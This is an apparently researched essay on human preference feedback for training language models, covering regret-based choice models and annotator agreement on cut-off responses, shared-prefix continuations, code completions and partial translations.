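If people choose by regret, reward models that assume partial return learn advantages instead of rewards, as *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows. The advantage of an action is the change it makes to V*. It is zero for the best available action and negative for any other. The advantages along a segment add up to the negative of its regret, so a program that looks for rewards to explain regret-based choices will find advantages.

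In theory this mistake is harmless. The best action always has an advantage of zero, so the highest possible total from any point is zero, and only taking a best action every time achieves it. The mistake can even help, because the advantage is negative at the exact step where things went wrong. In the algebra example, that is the token with the wrong sign, provided the wrong sign lowers V*.

In practice, the learned numbers contain errors. The most troublesome is a constant added to every step. It has no effect on choices between segments of equal length, so the data can't rule it out. In the grid worlds, the constant could give a positive total to a route that returned to its starting point, and the system would repeat that route forever instead of finishing the task. If all such loops had negative totals, the system would end the task as soon as it could, even when that was wrong.

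For text, the equivalent would be a length bias. Suppose a reward model learns from prefixes cut at the same token and gives every token an extra 0.01. This changes no comparison in its training data, but it adds 4 more points to a 500-token response than to a 100-token one. In the grid worlds, Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including segments that ran past the end of the task, with zero reward for the extra steps. For text, it might help to include some pairs in which one response has finished.

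The same paper reinterprets how companies train chatbots. The usual method treats a whole response as one action and maximises its score, as if later turns of the conversation didn't matter. This is hard to justify under partial return, since rewards from later turns should count too, but it makes sense under regret, because an advantage already includes the effect on everything that follows. The training algorithm is the same either way, so we can't tell from the success of chatbots which formula describes their annotators.

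### Changing how people choose

Developers could choose a formula first and then try to get people to make choices that match it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery van in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They compared groups who received guidance with control groups, and counted how many choices matched the target formula.

| Intervention | Partial return: control → guided | Regret: control → guided |
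|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant figure beside each route | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach people to calculate it | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach it, then switch to a new task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the figures is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the true rewards. Teaching people either formula worked when they stayed with the same task. When they moved to a spaceship task with different rewards, only the partial-return lesson had an effect. Participants who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect they were tired.

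In the last experiment, the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" When people were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead, their choices matched partial return more often, by about ten percentage points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no measurable effect on how often choices matched regret, perhaps because people's choices were already close to it. Without guidance, regret matched around 70% of choices in the teaching and question experiments, and partial return matched around 54%. The two paths in each of these pairs started from the same point, as two partial responses to one prompt do.

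Participants also seemed to find regret more natural. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those who learned the regret rule rated it 6.3 on average, while those who learned the partial-return rule rated theirs 4.2.

These studies are small. The display experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had nine or ten. Their significance tests treat several hundred choices as independent observations, although the same few people made them, so the p-values make the results look more certain than they are. In the question experiment, the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants for poor comprehension or inattention.

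Greater conformity did not always produce better training data either. After people had learned to follow partial return, the reward functions learned from their choices led to worse driving than those learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the kind of ambiguity that comes from adding a constant to every step's reward.

### From grid worlds to text

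None of these human experiments involved judging text. The algebra and the distinction between a person's goals and their forecasts still apply to text. Within one response, text is simpler than some grid worlds, because adding a given token to a given prefix always has the same result. Chance enters when the user replies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a task in which tunnels moved the van to random places, and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which is close to asking for the value of an opening. The match with the intended formula rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%, which could easily be luck.

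The numbers from the van task are much less likely to carry over to text. The researchers had taught participants the rewards and could calculate the best route from every square, so they could tell which choice regret would predict. Nobody can calculate the best continuation of half an essay. Looking ahead is also easier on a map, where the destination is in view and most errors cost a few dollars. And every move in the van task has a cost, so choosing by partial return never amounted to chance, as it does when all the reward comes at the end.

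The effect of the question's wording probably carries over to cut-off text in some form, because it doesn't depend on maps or vans. Annotators could be given an instruction such as "Choose the opening that this model is more likely to finish correctly", ideally after seeing how the model usually finishes. Without one, two people with the same taste and the same skill at algebra could make opposite choices about the sign error, because one imagines an expert finishing the response and the other imagines the model finishing it. Their choices would count as a disagreement even though each person had correctly answered a different question.

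## How well do annotators agree on responses that are cut off?

Only two studies seem to have directly measured how well annotators agree on cut-off responses. Agreement was very low in one and nearly as high as on complete responses in the other. An agreement figure for cut-off responses is hard to interpret without one for complete responses, because people often disagree about complete responses too.

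### Agreement on complete responses

The 73% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors is relatively high. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists earlier figures of 73–77% for summaries and 63% for a widely used Anthropic dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs from the Anthropic dataset. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which means that two people agree on roughly 62% of pairs if each side wins about half the time. The annotators' choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time.

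In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students labeled 720 pairs of responses from the Anthropic data, with two students per pair. Students could say that they had no preference. The two students gave the same answer for 59% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.40. For another 22%, one student picked a response and the other had no preference. They chose opposite responses for the remaining 19%.

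The students also rated every response separately on a five-point scale. A student's ratings implied the same preference as that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. The pairs that students disagreed about most when choosing were mostly different from the pairs they disagreed about most when rating. Changing the task can therefore create or remove disagreement about the same texts, and hiding the endings is a bigger change than asking for ratings instead of choices.

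Annotators are also not always consistent with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, only 68.0% of repeated choices favoured the same response as before. The researchers found the "slightly better" choices so unstable that they built and tested their reward model using only the "much better" choices, which were 291 of the 821 usable judgements.

More annotators can make up for some of this. Broukhim and colleagues had people rate responses with a slider from 1 to 100, and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It was 0.24 for one reader and 0.74 for the average of about nine. A standard formula links the two numbers. If R₁ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

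Rₖ = k R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) R₁)

If cutting the responses off halved a single reader's reliability to 0.12, the combined reliability of nine readers would be only 0.55, and it would take about 21 readers to get back to 0.74. Feedback on cut-off responses could therefore still be useful despite low agreement, but it would need more readers.

The formula assumes that errors are random, though. If most annotators overlook the sign error in a tidy opening, adding more annotators will only make the wrong label look more certain.

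### When there is nothing to prefer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that measuring preferences is a social-science problem, and that AI developers have mostly ignored what social scientists know about it. Survey researchers found decades ago that people answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the results. In other cases, people form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

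Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in existing ratings of AI responses. In one dataset, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two identical or very similar exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these cases (19.9%). One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the assistant offers to help. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

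The researchers examined 44 of the inconsistent cases, all with identical text, and attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference. They judged this largely by asking whether the text gave anyone a reason to prefer something, so the conclusion that bland text produces ratings that reflect no real preference follows partly from their method.

A response cut off after "Good question! There are several things to" gives an annotator little to judge. Another ten words might include the bad advice to put butter on a burn, and then most people would have a preference. Agreement should therefore depend heavily on where the response is cut off, and a single average for all cut-off responses would hide this variation.

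Having annotators label the same responses twice would help explain low agreement. An annotator with no real preference will often change their answer the second time, while one who always imagines an expert finishing the response will tend to repeat theirs but still disagree with a colleague who imagines the current model finishing it. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, checking each person's consistency can't detect differences in how people interpret the question. Comparing annotators' agreement with themselves to their agreement with each other can at least suggest which problem is present. Neither of the two direct studies of cut-off responses reports repeated labels.

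Inconsistent answers don't always cancel out. In a second dataset, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half gave scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

### Two direct measurements

The lower figure comes from *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, in which a language model graded answers to mathematics and medical questions. To check its grades, the researchers had four people label 48 responses as correct, incorrect or erroneous without seeing the model's grades. On the 38 complete responses, pairs of annotators agreed 77.6% of the time on average. The mean kappa was 0.63 on these responses and 0.14 on the ten that were cut off. The researchers left those ten out of their main comparison because a reply that stops mid-derivation "has no clear label".

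The paper gives no margin of error for the kappa of 0.14, but it can be roughly estimated. The figures for complete responses imply a chance agreement of about 39%. If chance agreement was the same for the cut-off responses, annotators gave matching labels about 48% of the time. For a single pair of annotators and ten responses, the 95% margin of error on kappa would then be about ±0.5. Averaging over the six possible pairs of annotators narrows the margin, but by less than if each pair had read different responses.

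Each response also has a large effect on kappa in such a small sample. If the annotators had all agreed on a response that split them two against two, kappa would have been about 0.11 higher. Four or five such changes would have raised it to 0.63. So the drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The sample in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* was larger, and the drop in agreement was much smaller. Two people independently labelled 300 answers that small open models had given to factual questions. Kappa was 0.83 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) on the 213 complete answers and 0.75 (0.61 to 0.86) on the 87 cut-off answers. The intervals overlap so much that the data are compatible with either no drop or a fairly large one.

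These annotators had a narrower question to answer. They marked an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the dataset's reference answer or included even one false specific detail, such as a name, date or number, even if the main answer was right. They could look up anything the reference answer didn't settle. Vague answers, incomplete answers and "I am not sure" didn't count as hallucinations.

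| | *Are You Sure You're Sure?* | *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* |
|---|---|---|
| Task for annotators | Label the answer correct, incorrect or erroneous | Decide whether it contains a false claim |
| Subject | Mathematics and medicine | General knowledge and common misconceptions |
| Annotators per response | 4 | 2 |
| Kappa, complete responses | 0.63 (38 responses) | 0.83 (213 responses) |
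| Kappa, cut-off responses | 0.14 (10 responses) | 0.75 (87 responses) |

AI judges had more trouble with cut-off answers than the second human annotator did. The researchers gave several language models the same definition of a hallucination and compared their labels with the first human annotator's. For the three best judges (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7), kappa was about 0.80 on complete answers and between 0.53 and 0.58 on cut-off ones. This drop is too large to put down to chance, unlike the difference for the two human annotators.

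These results don't establish that people handle missing endings better than AI judges do. On cut-off answers, the interval for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the three AI judges, runs from 0.47 to 0.69 and overlaps with the second annotator's. The AI figures also cover all 900 answers, while the second annotator labelled only a third. Newer models have since replaced all three judges.

### Length, subject or question?

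Cut-off responses are usually long, because they stop when they reach a length limit. Longer responses contain more claims for two annotators to disagree about. If the annotators had a 2% chance of disagreeing about each claim, they would disagree about at least one claim in 6% of responses with three claims and in 18% of responses with ten.

Length explains most of the AI judges' drop in agreement. The three best judges disagreed with the first annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, and 20–23% of cut-off answers. Being cut off added only a few percentage points to the disagreement over long answers, so the researchers conclude that the problem isn't specific to cut-off text. They don't give the same breakdown for the two people, though length could well affect them in the same way.

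The cut-off answers also differ from the complete ones in subject matter. Of the 258 cut-off answers, 192 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead the reader to repeat a common misconception. The two annotators agreed less on TruthfulQA in general (kappa 0.69) than on the other two sets (0.80 and 0.83). Even the small drop from 0.83 to 0.75 might therefore come from harder questions rather than from the cuts.

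The ten cut-off responses in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* were probably unusual in similar ways. One of the two models whose answers the annotators labelled, Qwen3-4B, wrote around 1,500 characters when nothing in the prompt asked it to be brief, and about 89% of those replies ran into the limit. When the prompt did ask for a concise answer, the share was between 21% and 38%. The cut-off responses are therefore likely to have been longer than the complete ones and to have come mainly from one model. Those reasons alone would lead one to expect some loss of agreement, but the fall from 0.63 to 0.14 is much steeper than the one between the two people in the larger study, and about twice as steep as the falls for its three best AI judges. (A weaker judge, Gemma-2-9B, did fall as far, from 0.63 to 0.13, but its instructions in that test defined a hallucination differently from the annotators'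 instructions.)

The wording of the task is a more promising explanation for the disagreement. Whether a mathematical solution is correct depends mostly on its last line, which a cut-off solution doesn't have, and the annotators had no label for "unfinished". One annotator could reasonably label a flawless first half "correct" because everything so far is right, while another could reasonably label it "incorrect" because it never gives an answer.

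Annotators can judge whether a partial response contains a false claim without guessing how it ends. Under the rule in the larger study, only a "no" might change once the rest of the text appears. If the opening gives a false date, the whole response contains a false date, unless the model later retracts it, a case the rule doesn't cover. The half-finished algebra from earlier has no final answer to mark as correct or incorrect, but anyone who checks the signs can tell that it contains an error, because it has −10 where +10 should be.

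This suggests that annotators still agree on cut-off responses when the question is about the text they can see. That is one interpretation of two studies, and nobody has tested it. The studies also differ in subject, length, models and number of labels, and the low agreement figure is based on ten responses. A direct test would ask the same people both questions about the same cut-off texts.

Scores from AI judges provide a little indirect support. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares five AI judges' scores for 35 cut-off and 365 complete responses from an AI dental hygiene coach. All five judges gave the cut-off responses lower marks for following instructions, and four gave them clearly lower marks for relevance. In one case, the hallucination rate hardly changed while another score fell from 0.990 to 0.607. Missing endings seem to affect some ratings much more than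 others. They can also go unnoticed. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the cut-off responses a slightly higher completeness score than the complete ones (0.807 against 0.781). These figures measure how harsh the judges were, not whether they agreed with people, and all the cut-off responses came from one model.

In both direct studies, annotators labelled single responses for correctness rather than giving preferences, and it isn't obvious whether preferences would be easier or harder to give. A pair can be easy to compare even if neither response has a clear label. Most people would prefer an unfinished but sound solution to one with a glaring mistake in the first line. On the other hand, everyone in the larger study would give the same label to two openings free of false claims, but annotators might have no basis for choosing between them.

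### Readers who stop early

Annotators don't always read all of a complete response. De Langis and colleagues found this by recording what people read before they chose. They recruited 300 native English speakers online and paid each of them $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs. All the text on the screen was blurred, and participants had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. The researchers counted a word as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. The responses averaged about 136 words, and the researchers left the very longest items out of the sample.

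People read 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompts by this measure. Even a careful reader wouldn't reach 100%, because the eye and the mouse pass quickly over words such as "a" and "the". The pattern of skipping is more telling. Participants rarely skipped words at the start of a response and did so more and more towards the end. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. (These counts are far below 45% of the text, so they evidently rest on a stricter definition of skipping.)

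De Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognise the worse response early and don't bother to finish it. This is plausible, but not finishing a response could also lead people to reject it. Someone who loses interest halfway through may miss the best part.

Annotators who read less did not disagree more, which suggests that missing the end of a response didn't make their choices unreliable. Pairs who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.683).

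Other habits did go with agreement:

- People went back to something they had already read in 54% of trials. They returned to the response they eventually chose more often (38.4%) than to the one they rejected (25.4%). This kind of re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed.
- In 17.7% of trials they went back and forth between the two responses, and this was more common among annotators who disagreed.
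- Annotators who disagreed also read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315.

Annotators seem to go back and forth and read slowly when a pair is difficult, so disagreement in this data probably comes more from pairs that are hard to judge than from careless reading.

The method itself may have encouraged skipping, because uncovering blurred text with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading. Seven of the 68 people who answered a survey after a pilot study complained about having to do this. The researchers still advise developers to encourage annotators to finish reading both responses, for example by asking comprehension questions about the later parts.

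### Choosing to stop and having no choice

The mouse-tracking results don't show that endings hardly matter, or that annotators would do just as well with cut-off responses, because readers who stop early choose when to stop. They read on until they think they have seen enough, whereas a cut at a fixed token falls in the same place whether or not the choice is already clear.

Suppose the openings are enough to judge 60% of pairs, while the other 40% depend on the endings. Suppose also that two annotators with access to whole responses agree on 80% of pairs of either kind. If they can choose when to stop reading, they will stop early only when the openings are enough, so reading less won't lower their agreement. A comparison like the one above would then find no link between how much annotators read and how often they agree. But if every response is cut in half, the annotators can only guess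 on the 40% of pairs that depend on the endings, and they will agree on half of those. Overall agreement falls to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%.

Early stoppers also know more about the part they didn't read. They know the response has an ending, can see roughly how long the unread part is even when the text is blurred, and can go back to check it if the other response turns out to be better than expected. They don't have to decide whether an expert or the current model will write the rest, because it is already written.

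Broukhim and colleagues incidentally compared raters who had to finish each response with raters who could stop early. Half their participants heard the responses as audio and had to play each one to the end before they could replay it or skip around. The others read the same responses as text. A single listener's ratings had a reliability of 0.31, compared with 0.24 for a single reader. The difference fits the idea that endings help people agree, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.094). Listening also changed which responses people preferred. The average listener and the average reader favoured the same response in only 53 of 100 pairs, about as often as expected by chance.

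No published study seems to have shown people the same pairs of responses both whole and cut off and compared how well they agreed. Such a study wouldn't need to be large. Researchers would need about 340 pairs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 73% to 63%. With two annotators per pair and different people in each condition, that comes to 1,360 choices, less than half the number that de Langis and colleagues collected. Each extra condition, such as another cutting point or a second wording of the question, would add 680 choices.

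## Is it easier to choose between continuations of the same text?

Choosing between continuations of the same text is often no easier than choosing between two separate cut-off responses. Separate responses can differ in approach, tone, layout and accuracy all at once. Continuations of the same prefix differ only in the new text, but that difference may be too small to matter or may only have effects later.

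### What a shared prefix takes away

Write p for the shared prefix, and a and b for the two continuations. Both candidates have earned the same reward within p, so it cancels, and the difference in value is

V(pa) − V(pb) = [G(a) − G(b)] + [F(pa) − F(pb)]

Here G(a) is the reward earned within continuation a, and F(pa) is the reward expected after it. Annotators who dislike the prefix can ignore that when comparing the continuations. They still have to predict what follows each one, unless both continuations finish the response or neither affects what comes next.

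A shared prefix also saves reading, which is why Ziegler and colleagues offered people four continuations at a time. With a 48-token excerpt and 20-token continuations, someone who picks the best of four reads 128 tokens and shows that they prefer it to the other three. That is about 43 tokens per comparison, versus 88 with two options.

However, the continuations may hardly differ, especially if they are short. Suppose a solution to the train problem has reached "One hour after 9:40 is 10:40", and the candidates are "Another 25 minutes makes it 11:05" and "Add the last 25 minutes to get 11:05". If their scores differ by 0.1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the higher-scoring one a 52.5% chance of being chosen, and two annotators would make the same choice 50.1% of the time. If the scores differed by 2, they would agree 79% of the time.

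Sometimes an important difference between two continuations isn't visible yet. Suppose the task is to solve √(x + 6) = x. One continuation squares both sides, which is the standard method and correct so far. But squaring introduces a false solution, x = −2, alongside the true one, x = 3, so the response will end up wrong unless it later rules out x = −2. The other continuation tries whole numbers and quickly finds x = 3, but hasn't shown that there are no other solutions. To choose between them, an annotator has to guess how each response will continue.

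### One sentence and one criterion

Ziegler and colleagues' experiment with book excerpts avoided most of this guessing. The researchers kept only continuations with a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 and cut each one at that stop, so people did not see sentences that broke off in the middle.

In one task, people chose the most "positive and happy" of the four continuations, considering the moods of the characters and the narrator and the mood that events implied. In the other, they chose the most "vividly descriptive" one, counting only physical details. Readers can judge both qualities from the continuation itself, whatever happens next in the story. People also didn't have to judge coherence, because the researchers relied on the penalty for drifting from the model's original way of writing to keep the stories coherent.

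The choices were good enough to train on. Three people judged each excerpt, and the majority preferred the continuation from a model trained on 5,000 choices to the original model's for 88% of excerpts in the sentiment task and 86% in the descriptiveness task. The new model also beat one trained on an automatic sentiment score, by 77% to 23%. Training on 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

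Agreement was much less impressive. Ziegler and colleagues compared the hired labellers' choices with one another and with the researchers' own choices, using 100 of the sentiment items and 100 from a separate task on summaries of Reddit posts. With four options, people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The figures in brackets are the corresponding kappas.

| Who chose | Most positive continuation | Best summary |
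|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% (0.25) | 38% (0.17) |
| Two researchers | 62% (0.49) | 61% (0.48) |

The researchers agreed equally well on cheerful sentences and summaries, and the labellers agreed less on the sentences, though a single sentence might seem easier to judge than a complete summary. Agreement differed more between the two groups than between the two tasks. The researchers had designed the task and presumably shared an idea of what they wanted, while the labellers had short instructions and about 50 worked examples.

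Labels this noisy can still train a good model, because a reward model averages over thousands of them. The final test was also easier than the training task, because people compared continuations from two different models rather than four samples from the same model, which were often similar. For example, after an excerpt set in a police station, one of the original model's continuations was "May we speak to the police officer, sir?", while one of the trained model's began "The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them". Most readers could easily tell which is happier. But the judges in that test came from the same workforce as the labellers, so the 88% is mainly evidence that the model had learned this workforce's taste.

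People can agree better than this when the criterion is more specific. In *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on steering a model's text towards a chosen concept, three graduate students read prefixes and continuations and rated from 0 to 2 how far each continuation had shifted towards a named concept. Their instructions included two worked examples for each score, and their overall agreement on 200 items was 0.74. If that is the raw share of matching ratings, some of it is due to chance.

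### A paragraph of new text

*RANKGEN* (Krishna, Chang and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that scores how well a continuation fits a prefix. Its human tests used longer passages. Annotators, almost all of them English teachers or writers, read a prefix of 200 to 250 words and chose between two continuations of 80 to 100 words.

In the first test, one option was the text that came next in a book or Wikipedia article, and the other was a passage from elsewhere in the same document, so people had written both. Annotators picked the true continuation 94.5% of the time for books and 91.0% for Wikipedia. When the researchers used their scoring model to find wrong passages that seemed to fit, accuracy fell to 82.0% for books but stayed at 90.5% for Wikipedia.

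These figures probably overstate how accurate people in general would be, because annotators had to get at least 80% right on 20 pairs of the same kind to qualify, and only about half of the freelancers passed. But the figures do show that capable readers can use a shared prefix to choose accurately when one option clearly doesn't belong.

Agreement was lower in the second test, where a language model wrote both continuations, one with ordinary sampling and the other with sampling guided by the scoring model. Three annotators judged each of 200 pairs and were unanimous on 51%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35. On average, any two annotators therefore agreed on about 67% of pairs (the 51%, plus a third of the remaining 49%), a little less than Ouyang and colleagues' contractors did on complete responses. The majority still preferred the guided version in 74.5% of pairs.

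Agreement was higher when the two methods differed more in quality. With the weaker of two language models, a small version of GPT-2, the guided text won 81% of pairs and kappa was 0.40. With the stronger model, it won 68% and kappa was 0.29. Today's models write far better than either, so two of their continuations may often be harder to tell apart.

The annotators also explained each choice in one to three sentences. Among the reasons for preferring the guided version, 81% concerned how the continuation fitted the prefix: whether it stayed on topic, followed on naturally, avoided contradictions or kept the same style. So although only the continuations differ, people can't judge them without knowing the prefix well. They could judge poorly if they read the prefix once and forget it. In de Langis and colleagues' study of complete responses, people rarely went back to the prompt.

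Garcés Arias (2026), in *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation*, analysed ratings instead of choices. Two people had rated the overall quality of 300 continuations on a five-point scale. Each of 50 news or encyclopaedia openings had six continuations, one by a person and five by a model. Agreement between the raters, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.324. Their ratings were within one point of each other for 82.7% of the continuations.

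People can value different things when they rate "overall quality", and these two raters apparently did. An automatic score based on how predictable and unrepetitive the text was had a correlation of 0.554 with one person's ratings and 0.300 with the other's. Separate ratings may also differ because one person is stricter than another, a problem that choosing between continuations avoids. Ziegler and colleagues first tried ratings from 1 to 10 and gave them up partly for this reason. The two raters might therefore have agreed more if they had chosen the better of two continuations.

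In the same study, the correlation between one automatic measure and the ratings of full continuations was 0.139 higher (95% interval 0.019 to 0.261) when the measure was calculated from the first 128 tokens rather than the first 64. This is a hint that readers' opinions of a passage depend partly on things that a short excerpt leaves out, though a study of human judgements at different lengths would be much better evidence.

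### When the shared text is bad

A language model learns by continuing text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and many have worried that it makes errors build up. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a model continue both human-written and model-written prefixes to find out how serious exposure bias is.

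Each context started with 20 tokens from a Wikipedia article, followed by 20, 40 or 60 more from either the article or the model. The model then added 20 tokens. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk first saw only these new tokens and scored their quality from 0 to 5. The researchers then showed them the context and asked how consistent the new text was with it. This order kept mistakes in the context from affecting the quality score.

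Continuations of model-written prefixes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 points lower for quality, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They scored 0.11 to 0.13 points lower for consistency, or about 3%. Neither gap clearly grew with longer prefixes. Raters agreed with each other about 65% of the time.

He, Zhang and colleagues point out that the consistency score is a little unfair, because a poor prefix inevitably affects it. It is hard to write anything that fits well with a muddled paragraph. The 3% gap could therefore mean that the model wrote worse text after its own prefixes, that raters scored the new text lower because of flaws in the old text, or both.

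Comparing continuations has an advantage over rating them one at a time, because if both share a bad prefix, a penalty that applies equally to both cancels out. But this fails when the continuations respond to the mistake differently. Suppose the prefix ends "Another 25 minutes makes it 10:65." The continuation "The train arrives at 10:65" is consistent with the prefix but wrong, while "That isn't a real time, so it must be 11:05" contradicts the prefix but is right. A rater who has learned to value consistency might choose the first. Hiding the prefix wouldn't help, because it would also hide what the second continuation is correcting. The instructions for raters need to cover mistakes in the shared text.

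### Programmers and code completions

Code completion provides much more natural examples. As a programmer types, the editor suggests the next piece of code, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *Copilot Arena*, an extension for the VS Code editor that shows two completions from different models, one above the other in random order. Pressing Tab accepts the top one, Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one, and a programmer who wants neither can keep typing.

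Over three months, 1,642 users made 11,604 choices between completions, with a median time of seven seconds per choice. These users had context that an annotator with a cut-off response lacks. They were working on their own code, so they knew the prefix and had some idea of what should come next. Most of the tasks also involved filling a gap in existing code, where they could see what followed the gap.

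The choices were consistent enough overall to sort ten models into three tiers. The ranking correlated at 0.62 with one based on people's choices between chatbots' answers to coding questions, but at 0.1 or less with most standard coding tests. These comparisons don't show whether two programmers would choose the same completion, which is hard to measure in normal use because each person is working on different code.

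The system served more than 4.5 million suggestions, and users chose a completion in far fewer than 1% of cases. They chose one less often when the completions took longer to appear, so ignoring both did not always mean that both were bad. The recorded choices probably come from easier cases than an annotator would face, because at least one option had to be worth accepting.

Choosing seems easier with a goal in mind. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of 20 programmers, describes a programmer who already knows roughly what a function should look like and uses suggestions to save typing. That programmer can compare each suggestion with a plan. Others in the study used the tool to explore when they weren't sure how to proceed. According to a summary in *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023), having to pick from several suggestions could overload people.

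Most coding tools show one suggestion at a time and learn from whether the user accepts it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts accepted completions as positive examples, and ignored or dismissed ones as negative. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses acceptances and rejections to retrain its suggestion model throughout the day, with the model handling over 400 million requests daily. Cursor reports that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). In that case, most of the improvement came from showing fewer suggestions that people would have rejected, rather than from writing better ones.

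Accepting a suggestion doesn't prove that it was good, because problems may appear later. Developers can partly check for this by measuring how much accepted text survives. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports an experiment on VS Code users in which the developers removed a model that specialised in completions. Accepted suggestions per user fell by 22.45%, and the number of accepted characters still in place after 30 seconds fell by 18.99%. Measuring survival at 30 seconds can detect suggestions that users delete at once, but not bugs that appear a week later.

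Public evidence about individual choices is still limited. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that little research predicts which suggestions programmers will accept, partly because companies rarely release detailed usage logs. Many research systems don't use human choices. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, notes that completions are often fragments that can't be run, so researchers usually calculate rewards from the code that a programmer originally wrote. One system builds artificial preference pairs from this code, so its success isn't evidence of how well people choose.

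### Ratings of half-translated sentences

In interactive machine translation, a translator accepts or corrects the beginning of a sentence and the system suggests how to continue. Lam, Kreutzer and Riezler (2018), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation*, cite a 2014 user study in which this approach considerably reduced the effort of correcting translations. But correcting a translation requires more than stating a preference, because the translator has to supply the right words.

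Lam and colleagues wanted to replace corrections with ratings of partial translations, because rating should take less effort. Their system translates from French to English and requests a rating when it is unusually uncertain about the next words, and again at the end of the sentence. If a partial translation scores at least 0.8 out of 1, the system keeps it and continues from there.

With about five ratings per sentence, the system improved by 2.18 points on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations. A system that received one rating for each complete translation improved by 0.55 points. The extra ratings may account for some of this difference. More importantly, a program, not a person, calculated each rating by comparing the partial translation with an equally long part of a reference translation.

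The program's ratings can be quite unlike a translator's. One reference translation began "at a jerusalem day rally at tehran university in december 2001". The system's first word was "in", and the program gave it 0, though a translator would know that the sentence could start "In December 2001". In another case, the program gave "the answer we" a score of 0.70 because the reference had "the answer that we". The simulated feedback is worse than a person's would be in this respect, but better in that fatigue doesn't affect it and the same text always gets the same score.

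Lam and colleagues left tests with real people for later work and noted that someone would first have to design a suitable way to enter the ratings. Translation might be a good task for such tests. The translator knows from the source sentence what the rest has to convey, so rating a partial translation depends much less on guessing the ending than rating a half-finished essay does.

### Which choices are usable?

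None of these studies compared the same people's choices with and without a shared prefix, so we can't tell from them how much the prefix itself helps.

People don't need to predict the ending when they can judge the new text by a local criterion. This doesn't guarantee high agreement, since Ziegler and colleagues' labellers often disagreed about which sentence was happiest. Large differences between the options seem to help more. Krishna and colleagues' annotators were very accurate when one passage came from the wrong part of a book, but were unanimous much less often when the same model had written both options.

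It is unclear how long the continuations should be. Longer ones leave more room for a real difference, but annotators have more to read and more qualities to weigh against each other. Ziegler and colleagues used a sentence and Krishna and colleagues used a paragraph, but their questions, annotators and numbers of options also differed, so comparing their agreement figures doesn't show which length is better.

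The best practical evidence that a familiar goal makes choices useful comes from programmers, but it doesn't include a measure of agreement. In *FrankenReport* (2026), people rated drafts of report sections, and those who knew the topic better agreed with each other slightly more. Overall agreement (alpha) was 0.43.

Programmers can also decline to choose, and nearly always do. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers had to pick one of four continuations even if all four were equally cheerful. A "no real difference" button would probably make the remaining labels more consistent, but would leave fewer of them. It would help less with the equation with the square root, because an annotator may have a firm preference and be wrong about what the writer will do next.

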